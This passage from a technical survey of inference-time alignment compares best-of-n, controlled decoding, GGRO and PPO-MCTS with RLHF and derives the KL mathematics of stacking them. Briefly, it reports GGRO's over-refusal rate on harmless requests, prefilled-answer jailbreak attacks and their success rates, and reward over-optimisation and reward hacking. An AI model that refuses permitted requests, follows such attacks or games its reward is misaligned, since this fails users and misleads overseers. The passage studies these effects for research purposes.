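| 8 | 1.20 | 89% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

The bound can be far above the actual divergence when answers repeat. If the base model says "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the reward model favours "yes", best-of-8 returns "no" one time in 256. The actual divergence is then 0.67 nats, against a bound of 1.20, and it cannot exceed ln 2 (0.69) for any n. The bound is accurate for long answers. If no single answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 8 is below about 0.0001 nats, according to Beirami and colleagues' result.

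The table also shows that going from 16 to 64 drafts in best-of-n quadruples the computation but raises the highest possible win rate by only about four points.

### Choosing among passages

Mudgal and colleagues combined the two approaches in blockwise best-of-K. The base model drafts K continuations of M tokens each, the prefix scorer rates them, and the decoder keeps the best one. The process then repeats from there. The user sees the first M tokens as soon as the decoder picks them, whereas with best-of-n nothing appears until all the answers are complete.

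Selecting several times per answer also reaches a similar KL bound with fewer tokens than selecting once. For a 96-token answer split into 32-token passages, a decoder with K = 6 makes three selections and generates 576 tokens. The KL bound is about 0.96 nats per passage, or about 2.9 nats over all three. Best-of-50 on whole answers has almost the same bound, 2.93 nats, but generates 4,800 tokens.

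Mudgal and colleagues started from a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS, and compared the decoding methods with PPO, DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with extra regularisation. They plotted each method's gain against its KL divergence from the base model. The first reward was answer length, which a program can measure exactly. Blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in length and divergence, and both did better than all three training methods. Token-by-token control also did better than DPO and IPO.

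The ranking changed for helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger PaLM 2 model as judge. Token-by-token control improved little on the baselines. Blockwise selection did far better than PPO and IPO but did not match best-of-K on complete answers. On summaries, blockwise CD-Q also beat IPO but fell short of best-of-K. Smaller blocks generally gave worse results.

These comparisons hold KL divergence equal but ignore computation, where training has the advantage because a trained policy needs only one draft. Otherwise, the test if anything put blockwise selection at a disadvantage, because it used the upper bound on that method's divergence. The same paper also reports stacking experiments, in which blockwise selection runs on top of a DPO-trained model.

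Token-by-token control works for length but not for helpfulness. Length depends largely on the token that ends the text, and a scorer can learn when to discourage it. Helpfulness builds up over sentences, so one word rarely changes the expected reward by much. A scorer that picks the better of two finished answers only 63% of the time probably can't detect such small differences, but two 32-token passages may differ enough for it to detect.

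Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, found the same pattern on other tasks. A trained prefix scorer helped a lot when it ranked passages but barely helped when it reweighted tokens. In contrast, the log-probability difference between a tuned and an untuned model, the kind of signal DExperts uses, helped most on single tokens, at least for steering sentiment.

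They therefore used each signal where it worked, with pairs of small models reweighting the tokens and a prefix scorer choosing among the resulting passages. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, this raised Mistral-7B-Instruct from 19.51% to 26.51% and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct from 25.58% to 33.75%. The token reweighting works only if all the models share one vocabulary.

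### Intervening only where the model is unsure

Every method so far is limited to what the base model proposes. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, try to get past that limit with a decoder called GGRO. It measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are and intervenes only where the spread passes a threshold, because Lin and Zhang reason that models tend to go wrong where they are uncertain. There it uses the gradient of the reward to estimate how the score would change with a different token, and inserts the token with the largest estimated gain, even if the base model would hardly ever have written it. The base model continues from the inserted token, and after a few attempts the decoder keeps the segment that the reward model scores highest.

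The gain was largest on harmful requests where the attacker had already written the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 54.0% of these attacks, compared with 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with GGRO. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and kept everything else, the rate rose from 26.0% to 38.0%, so the inserted tokens account for much of the effect.

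The differences were smaller elsewhere. On MMLU-Pro, which has hard multiple-choice questions, GGRO answered 54.0% correctly, best-of-64 52.5%, and the unguided model 44.1%. GGRO took 367 minutes for 100 questions, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64, but it was slower on short dialogue answers. GGRO also refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64. On a 3-billion-parameter model with a weaker reward model, it reduced successful attacks only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

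### Is best-of-n the best way to select?

Lin and Zhang also ran best-of-n on MMLU-Pro questions with 2 to 48 drafts. As the number of drafts grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward of the selected answers kept rising. This over-optimisation happened without any training. Adding drafts makes it more likely that one of them gets an unusually high score because of an error in the reward model.

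Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n is a suboptimal way to use a reward model when the goal is a high average true reward, and they proposed a more complicated selection rule. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a different conclusion by changing the goal to win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected answer beats one from the base model. They argue that win rate fits practice better because people supply comparisons and nobody observes a "true" numerical reward.

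In this analysis, best-of-n can fall short in two ways. With too few drafts, the base model may never produce an answer as good as the target. With too many, the reward model's errors dominate. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable as it was under the base model, so if the reward model misranks a share ε of typical pairs, its error rate on the selected answers can be as high as n · ε. If ε is 2%, this limit is 16% for n = 8 and 100% for n = 50, which guarantees nothing. With a well-chosen n, however, no other rule that only samples answers from the base model and scores them can do better in general by more than a logarithmic factor.

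Choosing n well is difficult because nobody knows ε in practice. The reward model of Mudgal and colleagues disagreed with human choices on 29% of test pairs. Some of that disagreement probably comes from inconsistency among the human raters, but even an ε of 10% would leave no guarantee at n = 10.

Sriraman and Block offer a simple safeguard in which the decoder draws N answers, keeps the top N/M by reward, and returns one of them at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it chooses from the top 100. The chosen answer scores higher under the reward model than about 95% of the base model's answers, and drawing more samples no longer makes the errors worse. M still needs tuning, and the theory covers only methods that select among complete answers. It doesn't compare selection with RL or with guidance during generation.

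### Decoding against fine-grained RL

The detoxification experiment by Wu and colleagues is the only direct comparison of guided decoding and RL on fine-grained rewards. All the methods started from GPT-2 large and continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unguided | 0.192 | 9.58 |
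| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| RLHF, one reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| RLHF, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Ordinary RLHF, with a single reward, was hardly less toxic than DExperts, though its text was far more fluent.

The sentence-level rewards carried no extra information about the text as a whole. Each sentence's reward was the toxicity score of the text before it minus the score once it was added. If the running score goes from 0 to 0.05, then to 0.60, then to 0.55, the three rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05. They add up to −0.55, the same penalty a single reward would have given at the end, but most of it now falls on the second sentence, where the toxic passage is. Toxicity on the development prompts also fell much faster during training with these rewards.

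A decoder could use the same running score to choose between drafts of each sentence, but Wu and colleagues did not try this. They compared sentence-level RL with two decoding methods from 2021 that reweight single tokens. Judging by the later work on prefix scorers, single tokens are probably not the best unit for steering.

Decoding did better in a second comparison. Deng and Raffel tested their reward model on GPT-2 large with the same kind of prompts, against GeDi, DExperts and several trained models, including one trained by PPO. Their method reached the lowest toxicity and matched the trained models in the trade-off between toxicity and fluency. They also trained the reward model on a separate set of human ratings and measured toxicity with Perspective. The results cannot be compared with those of Wu and colleagues, because Deng and Raffel took the most toxic of 25 short continuations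 instead of four longer ones. Their PPO model was also not trained on sentence-level rewards.

Neither experiment ran a guided decoder on an RL-trained policy, though it would be easy. RL leaves GPT-2's vocabulary unchanged, and GeDi and DExperts need only the policy's next-token probabilities, so both would work on the sentence-level policy without modification. Running them would show whether they can reduce its toxicity below 0.081 and whether its perplexity would stay near 9.77.

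## What does the mathematics say about using both?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact solution, at least for an ideal policy that can represent any probability distribution. Guided decoding has one too, so we can calculate what happens when a decoder steers a policy already trained with RL. The result depends mostly on whether the decoder uses the same reward as the training did.

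### Two tilts with the same reward

Let p₀ be the base model and p₁ the policy that maximises expected reward minus β · KL(policy ‖ p₀). Then

p₁(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the same kind of tilt as in guided decoding, but it applies to complete answers. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β ln(p₁/p₀) + β ln Z, and substituting this into the training objective turns it, for any policy π, into

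β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ p₁)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals p₁, so p₁ is the only optimal policy.

Now let a decoder tilt p₁ by the same reward with strength λ. The exponents add:

p₂(y | x) ∝ p₁(y | x) · exp(λ · r) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp((1/β + λ) · r)

RL alone with a penalty of β/(1 + λβ) would have produced the same policy. For the β of 0.3 that Wu and colleagues used and a λ of 1, that penalty is 0.23.

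As an invented example, suppose a model can give only three outputs, and both β and λ are 1:

| Output | Reward | Base model | After RL | After RL and decoding | Single tilt of strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| C | +1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Guided decoding changes the output a great deal, but only in the direction that training had already taken. It also cannot improve the trade-off between reward and distance from the base model. As *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes, tilted distributions already achieve the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, and combining training with guided decoding produces another tilted distribution. The benefit is that the developer can choose the strength of the tilt after training.

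*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests how well this works in practice with a method called DeRa, which needs no reward model at decoding time because the ratio p₁/p₀ already contains the reward. Raising that ratio to a power m and multiplying by p₀ tilts p₀ toward higher reward with strength m/β. At m = 1 the result is the trained policy, and m = 2 is equivalent to guiding that policy with λ = 1/β.

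In the DeRa experiments, a summarisation model was trained with a penalty of β = 0.1. DeRa was then run on it with m from 0.5 to 10 and compared with models retrained at the matching penalties β/m, from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts and rated the two approaches about equally. Some settings above m = 1 beat the original policy, so the original penalty was too strong. With another model, which rewrote lists of arguments as prose, m = 2 reduced invented content, but at m = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and lost coherence. DeRa also runs two models for every token, which doubles decoding time and memory.

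### A second reward

If training uses reward r₁ and the decoder uses a different reward r₂, the stack becomes

p₂(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(r₁/β + λ · r₂)

RL would have produced this same policy from the combined reward r₁ + βλ · r₂, with the penalty still at β. Here the decoder adds r₂, which the weights were not trained on. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this equivalence to correct a trained model. Tilting an RLHF-trained policy away from answers that show an unwanted behaviour gives the same result as subtracting a penalty for that behaviour from the reward and running RLHF again.

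The equivalence also applies to the short, medium and long policies that Wu and colleagues trained with different relevance weights. With β = 0.3, raising the weight from 0.3 (medium) to 0.4 (short) adds a third of the relevance reward to the exponent. In the ideal case, a decoder that tilts the medium policy by the relevance reward would reproduce the short policy with λ = 1/3 and the long policy with λ = −1/3. One training run and an adjustable decoder could replace three runs, though Wu and colleagues did not try this.

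A developer could also train one policy per reward and combine them only at decoding time. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) shows that the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards is the product of the single-reward policies, each raised to its weight. This holds when the policies share the same base model and β, and the weights add to 1.

### When the KL costs add up

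Each method keeps its own step small, but the divergences of two successive tilts generally do not sum to the total divergence. Addition does work within one answer. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) explains that the expected divergences at the individual tokens sum to the divergence of the whole answer.

In the three-output example, RL moves the policy 0.30 nats from the base model, and decoding moves it another 0.24 nats from there. The final policy is 1.06 nats from the base model, about twice the sum. The missing part follows from the formula for p₁:

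KL(p₂ ‖ p₀) = KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) + KL(p₂ ‖ p₁) + (rise in average r₁ during decoding)/β

Decoding raised the average reward from 0.06 to 0.59, so with β = 1 the last term is 0.52, and the total is 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.52 = 1.06. The total equals the sum of the first two terms only if decoding leaves the average training reward unchanged. It is larger if decoding raises that reward and smaller if decoding lowers it.

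A second invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the output is a single number, which the base model draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is the number itself. A tilt of strength s moves the mean to s without changing the spread, and the KL divergence from the base model is s²/2 nats. A tilt that uses 2.5 nats therefore moves the mean to √5, or about 2.24. A second tilt of the same strength moves the mean to 4.47 and brings the total divergence to 10 nats.

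If the output instead consists of two independent numbers, and each push rewards a different one, the total is 5 nats. Partly related rewards fall in between:

| Correlation between the two rewards | Total after two pushes of 2.5 nats |
|---|---|
| 1 (same reward) | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 0 (independent) | 5 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 |

The bound for best-of-n has the same limitation, because it measures the distance from whichever model wrote the drafts. Best-of-16 moves the policy at most 1.84 nats from that model. If RL has already moved the policy 10 nats from the base model, and selection acts like a 1.84-nat push along the same reward, the final policy in the normal-distribution example would be about 20 nats from the base model, not the 12 that adding the two distances gives. A developer who uses KL divergence as a warning sign of over-optimisation should therefore measure it from the base model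 after both steps.

Real rewards fall between identical and independent. Ratings for accuracy and helpfulness probably overlap, so using one in training and the other in decoding is likely to cause more divergence from the base model than the sum of their separate divergences, but less than using the same reward twice.

### The value function a stacked decoder needs

So far the tilts have applied to complete answers, but most decoders choose one token at a time. To find the exact probability of the next token z, add up the tilted probabilities of all the answers that continue with it. This gives

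p₂(z | x, y) ∝ p₁(z | x, y) · E₁[exp(λ · R) | x, y, z]

where y is now the text so far, R is the reward of the finished answer, and E₁ is the average over all the ways in which the RL-trained policy, without guidance, could finish it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the ideal scorer of this kind a twist function. In Zhang's paper the logarithm of the same average, divided by λ, is the soft value.

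This differs from the controlled decoding formula, which takes the exponential of an average reward instead of the average of an exponential. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Q♯* that guiding with average rewards does not in general solve the KL-regularised RLHF problem. The theorem of Mudgal and colleagues is still correct, but it applies to optimising each token separately. Zhang proves that when token-level tilts use average rewards, their product matches the tilt over whole answers only if the normalising constants along an answer multiply to the same number for every answer, which is not guaranteed.

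Controlled decoding ranks an opening by its average ending, while FaRMA ranks it by its best one. The soft value also resolves this disagreement, because the better opening depends on the strength of guidance, λ. In an example from Rashid and colleagues, opening A leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and opening B always leads to 4. The soft value of A is 1.7 at λ = 0.1 and 5.3 at λ = 1, so B is better when λ is below about 0.34 and A is better above that.

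When the two methods are stacked, it matters just as much whose endings the scorer has learned to predict. Most prefix scorers learn from answers that the base model wrote, but the formula requires the endings of the RL-trained policy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the base model finishes correctly 30% of the time after opening A and 50% after opening B. RL with β = 1/3 multiplies the odds of a correct ending by e³, or about 20, which raises the two rates to about 90% and 95%. With λ = 1, the exact correction favours B over A by a factor of only 1.04. A scorer fitted to the base model would favour B by a factor of 1.23, steering the policy away from A because of a weakness that training has mostly removed.

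In this example, the old scorer at least ranks the openings correctly. If RL used a different reward, or improved some kinds of answer more than others, that ranking could also be wrong. For example, a policy that has learned to recover from opening A may do better with A than with B, while the old scorer still favors B.

There are two ways to get the right scorer. If RL reached its ideal solution and the decoder uses the same reward, a developer can convert the old one:

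E₁[exp(λ · R)] = E₀[exp((λ + 1/β) · R)] / E₀[exp(R/β)]

where E₀ is the average over the base model's own endings. This requires a scorer that predicts how often each reward occurs, because an average reward does not contain enough information. Zhou and colleagues train a scorer of this type, which also lets a developer change λ without training it again.

Fitting the scorer to the trained policy is more dependable. *Transfer Q Star* (2024) estimates the decoder's value function from an already aligned model and includes a variant for models aligned to a different reward.

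Even then, the scorer may fail once it starts to guide decoding, because the decoder will write openings that the policy alone rarely produces. Zhou and colleagues address this by training the scorer on answers that the guided decoder writes up to a random point and the unguided reference policy finishes. In a combined system, the RL-trained policy would replace the reference policy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their scorer gave higher accuracy than controlled decoding at a lower KL divergence.

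Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, use a simpler remedy. They train a value model on four answers per prompt from the base model, use it to guide decoding, and train it again on the guided answers. GPT-4 preferred the guided dialogue answers to the base model's 77.52% of the time. Both groups steered a reference model rather than a policy already trained with RL, so their results support the reasoning but do not measure the benefit of adding guided decoding to RL.

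### Rewards for finished segments

Fine-grained rewards arrive throughout the answer, but those already earned have no effect on the choice of the next token. Suppose the answer on atmospheric gases begins with the sentence about gravity, which earns 0.5 for accuracy and loses 0.3 for relevance. Every possible next token follows this sentence, so with λ = 1 each token's weight is multiplied by exp(0.2), or 1.22, and dividing by the sum of the weights removes this factor. Zhou and colleagues' theorem covers rewards that arrive during the answer, and only the rewards still to come appear in it.

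The cancellation fails if a reward model's score for an earlier segment changes as the text grows, which could happen with the models of Wu and colleagues because they read the whole answer. It also applies only to candidates that share the same text so far. The method of Zhao and colleagues keeps several partial answers at once, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. Those answers differ in their earlier text, so a version with segment rewards would have to include the rewards each has already received.

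A decoder that chooses the next token therefore needs a prediction of the remaining reward, which the fine-grained reward models do not supply. They can grade complete draft sentences, though, and the exact weight for such a draft is

exp(λ · reward of the sentence) · E₁[exp(λ · reward after the sentence)]

The reward models supply the first factor. A decoder that omits the second factor is exact only if every draft leads to equally good text later on.

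The completeness reward illustrates the effect of this omission. Suppose one draft of the third sentence is "Argon comes third" and another is "Nitrogen makes up about 78% of the air". Both are true, and the relevance model may well accept both, in which case each earns 0.8. Only the first brings the answer closer to naming all three gases, but the completeness model scores only finished answers, so it can't help the decoder choose between the drafts. A developer could train a prefix scorer for completeness alone, or select sentences with the first two models and then use the completeness model to choose among several finished answers.

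For toxicity, however, the sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant that cancels, so both versions of RL have the same ideal policy if there is no discounting. The sentence-level policy was less toxic because the denser rewards helped PPO find a good policy. An exact decoder would gain nothing from denser rewards, since it needs only a prediction of the final toxicity score. A real decoder might still benefit, because it is easier to score a finished sentence than to make a good prediction in the middle of one.

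### Where practice departs from the ideal

The formulas assume that RL reaches the policy p₁, but the results of Wu and colleagues suggest that it can fall far short. With an accuracy weight of 0.5 and a β of 0.3, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a true sentence by e^(1/0.3), or about 28, if nothing else changes. According to the factuality model, 74.9% of the supervised model's sentences were error-free. Multiplying the odds by 28 would raise that share to about 99%, but PPO raised it to only 81.6%.

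This comparison is rough because the other rewards compete with accuracy, the test answers came from greedy decoding, and no tilt helps much on questions that the base model almost never answers correctly. Still, the gap is wide enough that decoding with the same reward models might add some of the tilt that training did not produce. In that case, using both methods would be less redundant than the ideal formula implies.

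Decoding does not correct other errors in the trained policy. If training made a good answer ten times too unlikely relative to the alternatives, it is still ten times too unlikely after an exact tilt, because the decoder multiplies the probabilities that RL produced. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* bounds the loss from such errors in terms of how far each policy's log-probabilities are from their ideal values. The calculation also assumes the reward is correct, so any error in a reward model used for both steps counts twice.

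Scorers are also approximate. A token-level decoder adds the prefix scorer's error at every token, while a sentence-level decoder adds the reward model's error once per sentence, which is another reason to use fine-grained reward models on whole sentences.

The last assumption is that the decoder can sample from the tilted distribution, which it usually does by drafting and choosing. Soft best-of-n draws n drafts and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · r). Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, prove that its output approaches the ideal RLHF policy as n grows, if λ equals 1/β. (A policy meant for ordinary best-of-n should train on a transformed reward, as Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, show.)

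With few drafts, training and decoding can complement each other even when both use the same reward. Suppose the base model gives the only good answer once in 1,000 attempts, and that answer has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. An ideal tilt with λ = 5 would return the good answer 13% of the time. Eight drafts from the base model contain it only 0.8% of the time, so no way of choosing among them can do better. If RL first raises its probability to 5%, eight drafts contain it 34% of the time.

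Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, prove how many drafts are enough for soft best-of-n to approximate a tilt. For rewards between 0 and 1, 510 drafts guarantee a result within 0.1 nats of a tilt of strength 2, and 61 drafts guarantee the same for a tilt of strength 1. If training has already applied half of a total tilt of strength 2, the decoder therefore needs only about an eighth as many drafts for the same guarantee. Both numbers are for the worst case, and far fewer drafts are often enough.

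In the same paper, Geuter and colleagues let a small model write drafts for a large one and correct for the mismatch by adding the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities to each draft's score. The same correction could be applied to drafts from an RL-trained policy, p₁. The decoder would score each draft by λ · r + ln(p₀/p₁), where p₀ is the base model. The output would then approach the base model tilted by λ, just as it would without RL, but with fewer drafts, because p₁ writes good answers more often. This would require one extra pass of the base model over each draft.

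## Can the value model from training guide decoding?

Guided decoding from an RL-trained policy needs a scorer that predicts how well the policy would finish a partial text. PPO already trains one, the value model it uses to compute advantages, but developers usually discard it after training and generate text from the policy alone. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) introduces PPO-MCTS, which keeps the value model and uses it to guide Monte Carlo tree search over possible continuations.

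### How the search chooses a token

For each token it writes, PPO-MCTS builds a small tree. The root is the text so far, each branch adds one token, and each node is a longer piece of unfinished text. The search keeps a visit count N and an average value V̄ for every node, and a value Q for every branch. It then runs S simulations, each with four stages:

1. Select: starting at the root, the search follows the branch with the highest Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)) until it reaches a node it has not evaluated. Here s is the current node, a is a token, s′ is the node it leads to, p is the trained policy's probability and c is a constant. The second term favours probable tokens with few visits.
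2. Expand: the k most probable next tokens at the new node become its branches.
3. Evaluate: the value model scores the text at that node. For a finished text the reward model's score takes its place, if the decoder has access to that model.
4. Back up: on the way back to the root, the search adds one to each visit count and sets Q(s, a) to r(s, a) + γ · V̄(s′), where r is the reward for that single token, usually just the KL penalty. Each node's V̄ becomes the average of the Q values below it, weighted by visits.

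After the last simulation, the decoder picks a token with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the number of visits to that token's node. As τ approaches 0, the decoder always picks the most visited token.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", which the model has to continue in a positive tone. The policy's most probable next token is "bad". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that p is 0.6 for "bad", 0.3 for "person" and 0.1 for a third token, that the prompt has a value of 0.5, that c and γ are 1, and that there is no KL penalty. The first simulation tries "bad", which gets a value of 0.1. The selection score of "bad" is now 0.1 + 0.6 · √2/2, or 0.52. "Person" is still untried, so its score uses the prompt's value and is 0.5 + 0.3 · √2, or 0.92. The second simulation therefore tries "person", which gets 0.9. If the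 average below "person" stays at 0.9, the next two simulations also try it. "Person" ends with three visits and "bad" with one, so "person" is almost certain to be chosen at a low τ and has a 63% chance at τ = 2.

In this example, the untried tokens started with a Q of 0.5, their parent's value. Standard MCTS starts them at zero, which works badly here because the Q values from PPO can be in the tens. Suppose the prompt had a value of 20, "bad" had a value of 19.6, and c were 8, the researchers' setting. If "person" started at zero, its score would be only its exploration term, which reaches 8 · 0.3 · √50, or about 17, by the fiftieth simulation. All 50 simulations would go to "bad", and the search would amount to greedy decoding. In the sentiment experiment, starting Q at zero lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 78.8% and more than halved the variety of the text. A larger c restored the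 variety, but the success rate never passed 80%.

### Four tasks, two large gains

The researchers compared PPO-MCTS with ordinary sampling from the same PPO-trained policy:

| Task | Policy | S | PPO alone | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | GPT-2 large | 50 | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Negative continuations of positive prompts | GPT-2 large | 50 | 65.3% | 91.1% |
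| Maximum toxicity (lower is better) | GPT-2 large | 20 | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Question-answering accuracy | T5-large | 10 | 58.69% | 59.11% |
| Chatbot reward | LLaMA-7B | 20 | 1.718 | 1.753 |

In the sentiment task, a classifier supplied the training reward and was also used to evaluate whether each continuation of up to 20 tokens had the right tone. The search had no access to the classifier and used only the value model, which had learned from the classifier's scores. Perplexity fell slightly, so the text did not become less fluent by that measure.

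Some of the sentiment gain has little to do with the value model. With one simulation and one branch per token, the tree holds only the policy's most probable token, so PPO-MCTS becomes greedy decoding. Greedy decoding had a 64.1% success rate on the positive task, which accounts for about a third of the 34-point gain over sampling, but it wrote almost the same text every time. PPO-MCTS with 50 simulations gets the rest of the gain and keeps nearly all the variety of sampling.

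Human judges agreed about the tone. They rated the PPO-MCTS text more positive in 49% of comparisons and the plain PPO text more positive in 27%. When the goal was negative text, they favored PPO-MCTS by 47% to 29%. But they found the plain PPO text more on topic, by 44% to 37% for positive text and 50% to 30% for negative. Steering decoding hard towards one quality can evidently weaken another that the reward doesn't measure.

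The researchers measured toxicity by taking the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. PPO-MCTS reduced this maximum by 34%, while best-of-20, in which the value model chose among 20 candidates, reduced it by only 5%, to 0.178. Judges found the PPO-MCTS text less toxic in 27% of comparisons and the text from plain decoding less toxic in 19%.

The other two gains are small. In the question-answering task, the policy writes a statement of background knowledge, and a separate model uses it to answer a commonsense question. Average accuracy over five datasets rose by 0.42 percentage points, about one more correct answer in 240 questions. Liu and colleagues present this as a 12% increase in usefulness, because the statements from plain PPO had raised accuracy by only 3.62 points.

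The chatbot task is the closest to ordinary RLHF, since its reward model was trained on human choices in HH-RLHF. The average reward rose by 0.036, and the win rate in human evaluation was 5 points higher than for plain PPO. Answers could run to 256 tokens, so the value model had to predict reward much further ahead. The search left out the KL penalty because the decoder could not reproduce how the training code had rescaled the rewards. The researchers warn that leaving it out makes reward hacking more likely.

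### What the search and the value model each contribute

On the positive-sentiment task, the researchers also replaced parts of the method and tried longer training:

| Method | Success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, sampling | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-n, value model selects | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-n, reward model selects | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Value model picks each token, no search | 62.5% | 4.94 |
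| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO, 4 times more steps | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| PPO, 9 times more steps | 86.3% | 4.12 |
| PPO, 4 times more steps, then PPO-MCTS | 96.2% | 3.72 |

The value model is useless for choosing among finished texts, probably because PPO never trains it to match a finished text's reward. Developers who use it on unfinished text should still score complete answers with the reward model.

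The value model also does poorly without the search. In the version that picks each token directly, the value model scored the policy's ten most probable tokens, and the decoder sampled from those scores. This reduced fluency a lot and cut the average reward on the chatbot task to 0.895, about half that of plain PPO. The method apparently ignored the policy's own probabilities after making the shortlist, so it is a weaker test than the usual tilt of those probabilities. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that learned scorers judge single tokens poorly. The search looks several tokens ahead and averages many value estimates, which should cancel some of their errors.

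Replacing the value model with the reward model lowered performance on the sentiment task by about 6 points. On the chatbot task, it scored 1.700, slightly below plain PPO without search. The value model has the advantages of having learned from unfinished text and from how this particular policy finishes it, but this experiment can't separate their effects.

A policy trained for nine times more steps succeeded about as often as the original policy with PPO-MCTS. It needs no search at decoding time, but its text was less fluent. Search also helped after extra training, raising the success rate of the policy trained for four times more steps from 75.5% to 96.2%. Training for nine times more steps before searching gave no improvement over four.

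### What it costs

Each simulation calls the policy once and the value model once. If the two models are the same size, PPO-MCTS is about 2S times slower than ordinary sampling, or 100 times slower at S = 50. The decoder can reuse the part of the tree below the token it picks, but with S and k both at 50, this is guaranteed to save only one node per token.

Using fewer simulations moderately reduces the gain. The positive-sentiment success rate was 79.0% at S = 10, 82.9% at S = 20 and 86.7% at S = 50, so the last 8 points or so require five times as much compute for decoding. The decoder also has to hold a second model in memory.

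### When PPO's value model can't rank the options

A value model can be accurate overall but still be poor at ranking continuations of the same text, which is what guided decoding needs it to do. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this ranking ability on competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter policy. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution, estimated the true value of each resulting partial solution by letting the policy finish it 256 times, and checked whether PPO's value model gave the best one the highest score. For most of training, the value model did little better than chance.

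The same value models scored well on the standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in final rewards. Both findings can hold because a model that predicts 0.9 for easy problems and 0.1 for hard ones explains most of the variation in results but doesn't help choose the next step in either. The value models' errors also grew later in the solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect this is because the text there is less like what the models have memorised.

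*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, a robotics paper from 2026, has the same pattern in a very different setting.

*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) reports that a value model became good at predicting which of a robot's attempts would succeed after more training on the robot's own attempts. But its ranking of candidate actions at any given moment was still almost unrelated to how those actions turned out.

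The argument for value-guided decoding is that if a value model is exact for a policy, choosing the candidate with the highest predicted value at every step gives a policy at least as good as the original. One better choice followed by the old policy can't lower the expected reward, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that a weaker condition is enough. The chosen actions only have to be better than the policy's average action, on average over the situations that the guided policy reaches. A scorer that ranks at random doesn't meet this condition, because its choices are no better than the average action.

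PPO-MCTS may have avoided this problem on sentiment and toxicity because the texts were short and single words can change their tone. Mathematical solutions are longer, and most steps hardly affect the chance of success.

### Training a value model after RL

Many developers have no value model to keep, for example because they trained with GRPO, which instead judges each answer against others to the same prompt. In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) therefore train a value model after RL has finished. They run tree searches with the frozen policy to collect about 1.1 million value estimates, then fit the model to them. A second tree search uses this model to write programs one line at a time instead of one token at a time. The reward is the share of test cases that a program passes, so no human feedback is involved.

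They applied this to Qwen3-8B, an open model, after training with GRPO and with their own variant, ReST-GRPO, which starts some training attempts partway through earlier successful solutions. On 500 problems from APPS, a coding benchmark, the accuracy was:

| Policy | Alone | With value-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 11.8% | 41.5% |
| GRPO | 40.3% | 53.8% |
| ReST-GRPO | 56.5% | 64.2% |

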